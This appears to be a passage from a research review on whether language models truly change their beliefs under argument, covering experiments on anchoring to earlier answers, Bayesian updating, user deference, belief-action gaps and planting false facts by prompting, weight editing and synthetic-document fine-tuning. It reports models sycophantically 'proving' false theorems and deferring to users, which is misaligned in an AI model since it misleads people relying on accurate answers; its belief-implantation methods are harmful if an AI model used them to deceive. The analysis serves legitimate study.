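A model's own earlier answer can also hold it back, and an ordinary chat always leaves that answer in view. Kumaran and colleagues separated its influence from that of the incoming message. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and the questions about the latitudes of cities, and went as follows:

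1. The model chooses between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers record the probability of each.
2. A new prompt repeats the question. It either shows the model's first answer or replaces it with "xx".
3. The prompt says that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, has also answered. Its answer is the same, the opposite, or "xx".
4. The model gives its final answer.

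Each of the 2,000 questions had 36 versions, which combined two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy. The researchers invented both the other model and its answers. This experiment couldn't be run on people, because they can't forget their first answer when asked to.

| Advice | Answer changed, first answer hidden | Answer changed, first answer shown |
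|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12%, which follows from the other figures in its column, measures how often the answer changes because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. Opposing advice had a far larger effect. It also worked in the right direction, and more accurate advisers changed more answers. These results rule out instability as the main cause.

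Seeing its first answer made the model much less likely to change that answer, and raised its confidence in it by about 0.21, although it had received no new information. To test whether the model was just copying the displayed answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong number as its first answer. The model rejected the wrong number 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its real answer. So it was still using the question, at least when the question was trivial.

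The effect disappeared when they then told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model, with change rates of 33.2% when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect in six open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user.

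A model that resists an argument in a normal chat may therefore be sticking to its first answer, however good the argument is. Hiding that answer from the model rules out this explanation. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also changed their answers less when they could see their first answers, while a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

### How far should the model have moved?

Because the prompt states the adviser's accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how much an ideal reasoner would change its confidence. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and r is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

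new confidence = c(1 − r) ÷ [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%, so it should keep its answer. In log-odds, its confidence should fall by log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, however sure it was before.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's response to opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the ideal. In this example, that ratio would turn a fall of 17 percentage points into one of about 43, leaving the model 37% sure of its original answer, so it would switch answers. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is an average over many starting points and advisers. It can't hold in every case, since with a 90%-accurate adviser it would take the model's confidence below zero.

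The points at which Gemma changed its answer are easier to interpret. Under Bayes' rule, the model should change its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the answer should flip | Confidence at which Gemma flipped half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a question with two options, advice from someone who is right half the time carries no information and shouldn't change anyone's mind. Gemma still dropped answers it was fairly confident in after such advice, so it was not weighing the advice correctly.

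Gemma was not necessarily being sycophantic, since the adviser was another program and there was no person to please. Kumaran and colleagues add that sycophancy should exaggerate the effect of agreeing advice as well as opposing advice, whereas agreeing advice had only 1.095 times its ideal effect. That argument is weaker than it looks, because confidence can't rise above 100%. If a model is 80% sure and a 70%-accurate adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to just over 90%, so even a jump to complete certainty would be less than twice the ideal change.

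The benchmark also depends on which number counts as the model's starting confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used rescaled probabilities, and a rescaled 0.80 corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.99. If the model starts at 0.99, the same adviser should lower its confidence by only about one percentage point. The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although the prompt described both as trained on the same data.

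After opposing advice, Gemma updated too much when its first answer was hidden and too little when that answer was shown. Its confidence in the answer averaged 0.30 below the ideal in the first case and 0.09 above it in the second. The second case is closer to a normal chat, and its average error was smaller because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out.

Most real speakers don't have a stated accuracy, so Atwell and colleagues ask the model for the inputs to Bayes' rule. The model estimates how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They combine these estimates and compare the result with the probability the model states after seeing the evidence. This tests only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so it works even for moral questions with no agreed answer.

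Adding the user's belief increased the error where the model's estimate was already too high, and mostly reduced it where the estimate was too low. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second. This is largely arithmetic, since the comparison covers cases where the user's belief had raised the estimate, and raising a low estimate usually improves it. Still, it means that social pressure can move a model close to the Bayesian answer. The benchmark also gives the user's opinion no weight, so even a sensible response to a knowledgeable user counts as an error.

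### Asking for the opposite

A model that defends a user's false claim may have believed it all along. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this explanation in *BrokenMath* by asking eleven models to prove 501 false statements, which they made by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5 did best, but still produced a "proof" for 28.5% of the statements, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so for 70.1%.

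They then asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the true negation of each false statement. It tried in 97.7% of cases. It had also tried to prove 55.5% of the false statements, so it must have argued for both sides on at least 53% of the problems. A model with a settled belief in the false statement should have objected to proving the opposite, so such a belief can't explain most of its attempts to prove false statements.

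Petrov and colleagues conclude that the user's belief influenced the model's answer "rather than its own understanding". However, they counted attempts at a proof, not correct proofs, and a model that couldn't tell which statement was true would also try to prove whichever one it was given. Ignorance does seem to play a part. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 went along with 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. For Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was small.

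The request is also evidence, since the statements in competition problems that begin "Prove that" are nearly always true. Weaker models tried to prove the false theorem even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when the researchers made it look as if the model, rather than the user, had invented it. That resembles Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers.

The negation check would not be enough on its own in a study of persuasion, because a model that weighs arguments properly will also move towards either side if it hears only that side's case. The researcher would have to vary the quality of the arguments too, and see whether a bad argument for the false side moves the model as far as a good argument for the true one.

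### When going along is reasonable

The strongest objection is that a speaker's opinion is often good evidence. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and a user who is right about such questions 80% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 27%, so it should switch even without hearing an argument. Shapira and colleagues add that we should judge the switch by the evidence available at the time, which means the model was right to switch even if the user turns out to be wrong.

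They also found that deference to users and openness to good evidence tend to go together. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a reliable source's answer 98%. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from sources the prompt described as reliable. Telling a model not to defer to the user lowered both of its figures, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

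An experiment on two smaller open models suggests that deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections are linked inside the model. Shapira and colleagues searched for weights that supported sycophantic answers, using only examples in which the source was a user, and set 1,000 of them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. Their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

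This makes it much harder to infer insincerity when a model follows a user. But following the user is still unreasonable in some cases. Under any sensible theory of evidence, a coin toss or a random string is not a reason for a model to drop a correct answer.

Departing from Bayes' rule doesn't prove insincerity either. People misjudge evidence in well-documented ways, such as ignoring how common something is to begin with, and we don't conclude that they are pretending to believe the result. Gemma gave too much weight to another program's advice, and the simplest explanation is that it is bad at weighing advice. We can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a change was warranted, but not whether it was sincere.

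A shift is better evidence of compliance when it depends on who is watching, or on what the speaker can do to the model, while the evidence stays the same. GPT-5.1's response to the performance review fits that description, but it concerned a choice of fruit on which the model had no view of its own. Shapira and colleagues looked for the same dependence on the audience in factual questions, where the newer models did have views to give up, and found little sign of it.

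## Do a model's actions follow its changed answers?

Someone who has accepted a new view should act on it as well as state it. The controls that separate acceptance from compliance mostly compare what a model writes when asked for its view, so they don't test whether the model acts on that view. To test this, researchers give a model a task that its view should affect, and compare what it does before and after an argument.

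### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng and colleagues tested this with six models and four treatments. In the debates, two models from different families took opposite sides and argued however they liked. In the persuasion treatment, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a single technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. Both treatments used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the other two treatments, a model worked alone, either reading and summarising a political text of up to 80,000 words or researching the text on the web. The seven conservative and seven progressive texts were by writers including Edmund Burke and Karl Marx, and the questions were about policies such as gun control.

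Each cell of the table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for the information technique.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
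| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its answers much more than its actions. Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite in the debates, and after web research five of the six models changed more actions than answers. Reducing the rate of changed answers by a fixed proportion therefore doesn't give the rate of changed actions.

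GPT-5 changed its answers least often after appeals to values (60.8% of the time) and most often after information (72.7%), but its actions changed 40–44% of the time whatever the persuasion technique. The techniques ranked differently when the model rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead of choosing a side. Appeals to values then changed its rating the most, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for information.

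### What counted as an action

For the moral dilemmas, the model only described what it would do. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform with loudspeakers and projections before the city has processed their permits. To get the stated answer, Geng and colleagues asked the model which of two positions it agreed with more. To get the behaviour, they told it that it was the city official and asked whether it would allow the performance, make the artists scale it down or stop it. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted the reply into one of the two positions. A compromise fits neither position well, so a small change in its wording could change which one GPT-5-mini chose.

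For the political topics, the model used simulated tools. In the immigration task, it worked at a border checkpoint and could list applicants, inspect their papers and record a decision. In the published example, the model denies entry to a French business traveller who has no documents, and the judge concludes that the model supports stricter immigration controls. The denial doesn't show this, because an official who thinks the rules are too strict may still turn away someone without papers as part of the job.

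The persuasion prompts make the distinction even harder to draw, because the persuader was instructed to change the other model's opinion on how it would respond to the problem. The conversation was partly about what to do, so a model that later did what the persuader argued for may have been following advice.

### Whether the same views changed

Geng and colleagues don't report how often the answer and the action changed on the same question, and the overall rates leave a wide range of possibilities. For GPT-5 under persuasion, if the rates cover the same questions,

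smallest possible overlap = 72.7% + 43.3% − 100% = 16.0%

largest possible overlap = 43.3%

If stated answers and behaviour changed independently, both would change on about 31% of the questions (72.7% × 43.3%). For Claude 4 Sonnet in the debates, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 24.9%. These figures would look the same if the two kinds of change were unrelated, so they don't establish the abstract's claim that behavioural changes align with stated ones.

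In the reading treatment, the answer and action measures don't seem to cover the same questions. The percentages for individual texts are consistent with 51 topics for the answers but about 39 for the actions. The summary figure of 23.3% for Grok 4's actions is also doubtful, because its action rates for the 14 texts average 32.5%. That average would mean that its actions changed more often than its answers.

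A changed action is weak evidence of a changed view unless actions are otherwise stable. None of the four treatments was a neutral conversation, so we can't tell how many actions would have changed anyway. As noted earlier, one small OpenAI model changed about a sixth of its multiple-choice answers when researchers asked twice. Random changes would mostly cancel out, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. It changed its action on between 23% and 33% of the topics after each of the 14 texts, but the net movement was only 2.5 points for the conservative texts and 8.4 for the progressive ones. By contrast, the share of Grok 4's actions that counted as conservative rose by 39 points from 29% after conservative texts.

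Even Grok 4's answers may have changed for reasons other than the arguments in the texts. In a follow-up on ten topics, Geng and colleagues blacked out the sentences in each text that were most relevant to the topic. With 200 sentences blacked out, Grok 4's stated answer still changed 90% of the time after conservative texts. They attribute the shifts to the overall framing of the text. A model that has just summarised 80,000 words of conservative prose may simply continue in that voice, which resembles Kelman's identification more than his internalization.

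### Answers change early and actions later

Geng and colleagues measured GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet at intervals during the ten rounds of persuasion. Most of the change in stated answers came early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. If the researchers had stopped after two rounds, they would have concluded that persuasion affects models' stated answers much more than their actions.

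A single belief could cause a model's stated answer to change before its actions do, even though the two then look like separate attitudes. Suppose a model initially gives the new position a probability of 0.30, and three rounds of argument raise this to 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. If the model states whichever position it considers more probable but acts on the new one only above 0.70, its answer changes in the first round and its action in the third. A higher threshold for action is often sensible because letting somebody through a border has consequences that stating an opinion about borders doesn't.

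Thresholds can't easily explain why Claude 4 Sonnet changed more actions than answers, unless its threshold for changing an action was lower than its threshold for changing an answer. By the tenth round, the conversation contains many recommendations about what to do, and the model may simply be copying one of them, which would also explain the delay. Tracking the probability of each action through the rounds, rather than only the final choice, would help to show whether a belief was changing gradually before the action changed.

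### Asking about one specific action

Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, from 1991, predicts what people do from their answers about the specific act instead of their general attitudes. A person's intention depends on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them (the subjective norm) and how far they feel able to do it (perceived behavioural control). The intention predicts the act. Each question names a target, an action, a context and a time, so a researcher would ask whether someone intends to take the bus to work next week rather than whether they care about the environment.

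In one large meta-analysis, people's intentions measured this way correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Broad personality traits rarely correlate with behaviour above 0.20. Earlier work had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires failed to predict their choices, and Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to know whether the models or the questionnaires were at fault.

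They gave 11 models a questionnaire based on Ajzen's theory and then a behavioural task. There were four tasks:

- **Risk-taking**: a card game in which the model decides how many cards to turn over, with penalties among them.
- **Sycophancy**: the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again.
- **Honesty**: the model answers a factual question, states its confidence, reviews the answer and states its confidence again.
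- **Implicit bias**: a word-sorting version of the Implicit Association Test, covering six kinds of stereotype.

Each questionnaire asked about one of two opposite policies, which for sycophancy were relying on independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. Each model ran each task 54 times, once for every combination of three temperatures, three random seeds, three system prompts and the two policies. The model was not told to act consistently with its questionnaire answers.

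When both steps took place in one conversation, the average correlation across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, close to the human benchmark. Including implicit bias lowered the average to 0.25. A standard personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing, as only three of its 88 correlations were statistically significant and two of those had the wrong sign.

The comparison with people is loose. The human figure describes differences between individuals, some of whom intend to exercise and do. The model figure describes differences between runs of the same model, which had just read about one policy in half the runs and about its opposite in the other half.

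### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for a match between a model's report and its behaviour. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both. Or the report may act as a prompt. If a model has just written that it intends to defer to others, that sentence is in its context when somebody disagrees, and deferring is consistent with what it wrote.

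To test whether the link came from a stable tendency or from the questionnaire acting as a prompt, the researchers ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. A stable tendency should still link the two, but the questionnaire can't prompt the behaviour when it isn't in the same conversation. The last two columns of the table show how closely the questionnaire scores and the behaviour each matched between the shared and separate conversations.

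| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Questionnaire across settings | Behaviour across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. The models gave fairly similar answers in both settings, but their behaviour no longer matched those answers, which suggests that the questionnaire had influenced how they behaved. Much of the link remained for honesty, though Kocielnik and colleagues call that result provisional because of how the two honesty policies relate to each other. When the tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation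 for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped sortings, and this result was stable. Kocielnik and colleagues take this as a sign of a common origin in training, which taught models to express unbiased intentions but left the associations in place. They compare it with people who try hard to suppress a bias and show more of it. But they also report that the usual correlation in people is weakly positive, around 0.15 to 0.25, so the models' correlation of −0.66 does not match the usual human pattern.

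Some of this may come from the scoring. The paper adjusts the sign of the behaviour score according to the policy in the questionnaire, so a model with a bias score of 0.8 in every run would score 0.8 in half the runs and −0.8 in the other half. These scores would look perfectly reproducible. They would also correlate strongly with the questionnaire if the model merely rated one policy higher than the other, even though its bias never varied. In the sycophancy results, behaviour in the two settings correlated at −0.96 for Qwen3 235B, which is another reason for suspicion because losing a prompt should bring a correlation towards zero.

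The separate-conversation test was also hard to pass. Once the policy is gone, a model's runs differ only in temperature, seed and system prompt, and a random seed is unlikely to give it a lasting disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tried again with 30 invented characters. The characters made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. They weakened the link for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving a model a character seems to affect how it describes itself more than how it acts.

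When a persuasion study asks for a model's new view and then tests its actions in the same conversation, the stated view may cause the action. Testing the actions in a fresh conversation would remove the argument as well as the stated view. A better design is to copy the conversation where the argument ends, then ask for the model's view in one copy and give it the task without asking in the other. If the model's actions still change in the second copy, its stated view can't be the cause, although the argument could still be prompting both the view and the action.

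### Do altruistic models act altruistically?

Differences between models are larger and more stable than differences between runs of one model, so comparing models is an easier way to test the shared-cause account. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models on three measures of altruism. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". They rated themselves on 15 statements, then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, answering only A or B.

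The word-sorting scores did not significantly predict the choices (correlation 0.22, p = 0.29). The self-ratings had a slightly higher correlation with the choices, 0.36, but it was also not significant. With only 24 models, these results are weak evidence that there is no relationship, since the data are compatible with correlations of up to 0.57 for the word-sorting scores and 0.66 for the self-ratings. In a pilot with eight models, the correlation between word-sorting scores and choices had been −0.63.

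The word-sorting test was unlikely to predict much, because a model can put "generous" under "other-interest" just by knowing what the word means, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1. Andric accepts that the test measures explicit associations between words, not unconscious attitudes.

The paper's main finding is that models overrate themselves. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the scale, while they chose the generous option 65.6% of the time, and for 18 of the 24 the self-rating was more than five points higher. However, the two percentages measure different things. The first comes from an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7:

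(5.65 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.775

A model with that rating need not choose the generous option 77.5% of the time. The right rate depends on the scenarios, and harder ones would have made every model's self-rating look more inflated. One scenario in the test asked whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and another asked whether to donate all of $100 or keep it all. The prompts also presented the choice as advice to a friend. A model that tells a friend not to jump into the water may be giving sound safety advice, but it would be scored as selfish.

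Andric used such stark choices because a pilot with a balanced third option had failed when every model chose that option every time. Removing it made the models' choices differ, but it also took away the choice that all of them would have made.

### Actions can change without persuasion

An argument can also change what a model does without changing its view. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade AI agents on controversial topics, then gave them an unrelated programming problem or web research task. For comparison, a second group did the same work after a neutral exchange with the same number of turns, and a third did it with no prior exchange. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

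On the web tasks, agents that had met a persuasive argument worked 56% longer than those that had a neutral exchange, and visited 16% more sites. The third group shows why the choice of baseline matters:

| Web research | No exchange | Neutral exchange | Persuasive exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

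The number of sites was almost the same after persuasion as with no exchange. The neutral exchange was the unusual condition, and it isn't clear why it made agents do less.

The persuasive exchange had a broadly similar effect on behaviour whether or not the agent had changed its stance. Combinations of character and persuasive tactic that changed more stances didn't reliably produce larger changes in behaviour either. If Jeong and colleagues had compared only the persuaded agents with the neutral group, they might have attributed the difference to a change of mind.

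The stance measure was unstable, so it would be surprising if it predicted the model's actions. Llama 3.1 8B ended with a changed stance in 86.7% of trials when the researchers used no persuasive tactic, and less often when they used one.

### Whether behaviour deserves to be the standard

Behaviour is arguably the most important measure, because a model that books flights or screens patients affects people through its actions. Tasks also differ from direct questions, so agreement between a model's actions and its answers is more informative.

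But a model's action is also generated text. "Deny" in the border task is a token, just as "No" is in answer to a question. Researchers could record the log-odds of "approve" over "deny" before and after an argument, and calculate a firmness and a push for the action. The action is another output in another context, and is no closer to a hidden true belief than the answer is.

An action also depends on goals as well as beliefs. An argument for mercy might lead the model to admit the traveller without documents while leaving all its beliefs about the traveller intact. And the way a researcher describes a decision can change it. Smolin and Wilder put the same choices to models in three equivalent forms. For a medical test, the model might read that it should act if the probability of disease exceeds one in three, that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or that acting is a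 bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Someone who wants the best expected result will act at the same probability each time:

threshold = 1 ÷ (2 + 1) = 33%

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when offered a bet than when asked for a direct decision. A researcher who asked for a direct decision before an argument and offered a bet afterwards could mistake the effect of the changed format for persuasion. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

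A model's behaviour can also reflect information that its stated answer leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then tested whether the decision helped predict who was ill beyond what the stated probability already predicted. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of disease but orders tests for only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The model's decisions then contain information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, but they were small in the strongest models. The test's only assumption about the model's preferences is that they depend on the action and the disease, not on other details of the case.

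It therefore seems wrong to judge the other measures by whether they match behaviour. Like the border task, choices to commit to an answer or withhold it and practical tasks after fine-tuning are useful because they show whether a change extends beyond the question the researcher asked.

### Predicting what a model will do next

The most useful experiment would be to argue with a model, measure how its token probabilities and stated view change, and test which change better predicts its later actions. No published study appears to have done this. Geng et al. and Jeong et al. measured answers and actions but not token probabilities. Smolin and Wilder, and Yamin et al., used stated probabilities but did not argue with their models.

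The closest experiment to a test of this question did not involve persuasion. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, navigate a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key before passing a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a move immediately and read the probabilities of the four possible moves. At some of these points, they also asked it separately about the maze, for example whether it held the key and whether there was a wall to its left.

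The model's preferred move changed an average of six times per decision before it settled. Of 682 such changes, only 14 (2.1%) coincided with a report about the current state switching between right and wrong. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

The 2.1% is less damning than it looks, because someone planning a route can change their mind about turning left without changing any belief about where the walls are. The reports also had some predictive value that the behavioural information lacked. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict when the model was about to replace a good move with a bad one. Adding the reports to the behavioural information raised the score from 0.273 to 0.334 on a measure suited to uncommon events, where 1 is perfect.

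They also ran something close to a persuasion test by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second-choice move was correct. The model's preference always switched to the suggested move when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Choices with a higher probability were thus more likely to hold, as with answers to multiple-choice questions, but the added sentence appeared as the model's own thought, not somebody else's argument.

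To extend this to persuasion, a researcher could fit

log-odds of the new action = a + b × push + c × change in stated confidence

to many arguments, including neutral messages, with the action measured in a copy of the conversation that contains neither reading. If b is large and c is near zero, the reports add nothing to the token probabilities, and the reverse result would favour the reports. A one-word answer couldn't stand in for stated confidence here, because it comes from the same distribution as the push.

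## Can harder tests and internal readings settle a disagreement?

When a model's token probabilities, stated answers and actions disagree after an argument, researchers can test the new view harder. They can set tasks that depend on it only indirectly, challenge it, or look inside the model for signs that it represents the view as true. Slocum and colleagues combined all of these into a measure of belief depth. They planted false facts in their models in three ways, rather than arguing for them, then checked how far the models treated each one like a fact learned in ordinary training.

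### Three ways to plant a false fact

For each of 24 false facts, they first wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the fact was true, with supporting reasons and consequences. In one of these worlds, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tried to get the fact into Llama 3.3 70B by one of three methods:

- **Prompting**: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as it could make it, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
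- **Direct editing**: a program called AlphaEdit altered the weights that link a subject to a property, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" would lead to 450°F. The researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and edited them one by one.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning**: a language model wrote the 40,000 documents in the form of articles, textbook passages and the like, and the researchers trained Llama on them as if they were ordinary pre-training text. They mixed in 40,000 real web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

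Some of the facts were much harder to believe than others. The "egregious" ones included a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and the "subtle" ones included a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were false news stories, dated before or after the model's training data ended.

### Using the fact where nobody mentions it

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should also use that belief when answering questions about other things. Slocum and colleagues called this generality. They tested it with practical tasks, such as the smart-oven program, and with questions about heat safety in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each reply as fitting the false world or the real one, and the researchers dropped replies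 that did not clearly fit either.

The prompted and fine-tuned models mostly used the false facts, except for the egregious ones in practical tasks, while the edited models mostly didn't. Editing often planted one aspect of a fact without its consequences.

Indirect questions also revealed a difference that direct ones missed. A model that the researchers fine-tuned on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as one fine-tuned on varied documents, but it did much worse when it had to apply the fact elsewhere. A before-and-after study using only the disputed question could miss the same difference.

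### Challenging the fact

The second part of belief depth is robustness. In one test, the researchers told the model that somebody had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. One planted claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights protections in 2022, though they actually rejected it. The fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that it had failed.

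The same contrast appeared in the other challenges, including the debates with a second model, although the prompted models had readily used the false facts in tasks. Extra reasoning made little difference to the fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, reasoning at length about the cake question, wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F. Across the six facts tested this way, the model switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

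Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting left the model's underlying belief unchanged. They may be right, but the challenge was itself an instruction to disregard what the model had been taught. For a prompted model, that teaching was a few sentences in the same context. The model may simply have followed the later instruction over the earlier one, which would be weak evidence of what it believed before the challenge.

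Models can also abandon ordinary knowledge when challenged strongly enough. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of a reply in which the model searched the web and found a detailed account contradicting the planted falsehood. Fine-tuned models then often abandoned the falsehood. But when the account supported the falsehood instead, the original model abandoned the truth to a similar extent for most kinds of fact. A belief that a model abandons under a challenge is therefore shallow only if the model keeps its ordinary knowledge under the same challenge.

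In a more telling comparison, the researchers told a model to pretend a false claim was true. It gave the false answer when asked directly, so the direct question couldn't distinguish pretence from belief. The researchers then invented situations in which the false answer would cause harm. For the subtle facts and the false news from before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the false claim much more often than the fine-tuned model did. A persuasion study could use the same test by waiting until a model has agreed with a user, then asking it for advice that would hurt somebody if the user were wrong.

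Slocum and colleagues also tested which measures taken before training predict its success. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for around 60% of the variation in success between facts on most of their tests. The model's own rating of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. This result is hardly conclusive, since it covers only 24 facts, and it concerns training rather than conversation, but it is a rare direct comparison of token probabilities and reports as predictors of a later change in belief.

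### What a truth probe reads

To compare internal representations, the researchers trained probes. They ran the model on statements they knew to be true or false and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at the last token of each statement. They then fitted weights w and a constant b so that

p(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

came out high for the true statements and low for the false ones, where h is the list of activations. The probe's training statements covered general knowledge and had nothing to do with the planted facts. Given one statement with the 350°F answer and one with the 450°F answer, it would count the false belief as planted only if it classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

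Facts planted by prompting passed this test about as well as facts planted by fine-tuning, and only the most egregious ones generally failed. So the prompted models represented these claims as true, even though they dropped the same kind of claim when challenged. The two results are compatible because the probe measures the model while the persuasive prompt is the main evidence in the context, and the challenge then changes that context. On this interpretation, the model did accept the claim, but only as long as nothing in the text contradicted it.

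The researchers then tried a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true facts that they hadn't planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe had an advantage because its training labels marked the other planted falsehoods as false. It caught most of the planted falsehoods, but among those planted by fine-tuning, it missed all the ones dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before the cutoff.

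Even where the probe succeeded, it may not have detected disbelief. The researchers found that one such probe relied on signals for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents that taught the model the fact contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly responded to their style.

### A model trained to believe its prompt

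Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model believe facts stated in its prompt as deeply as facts learned through fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document after a system prompt that stated the document's false fact inside a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and questioned the model about it.

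The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

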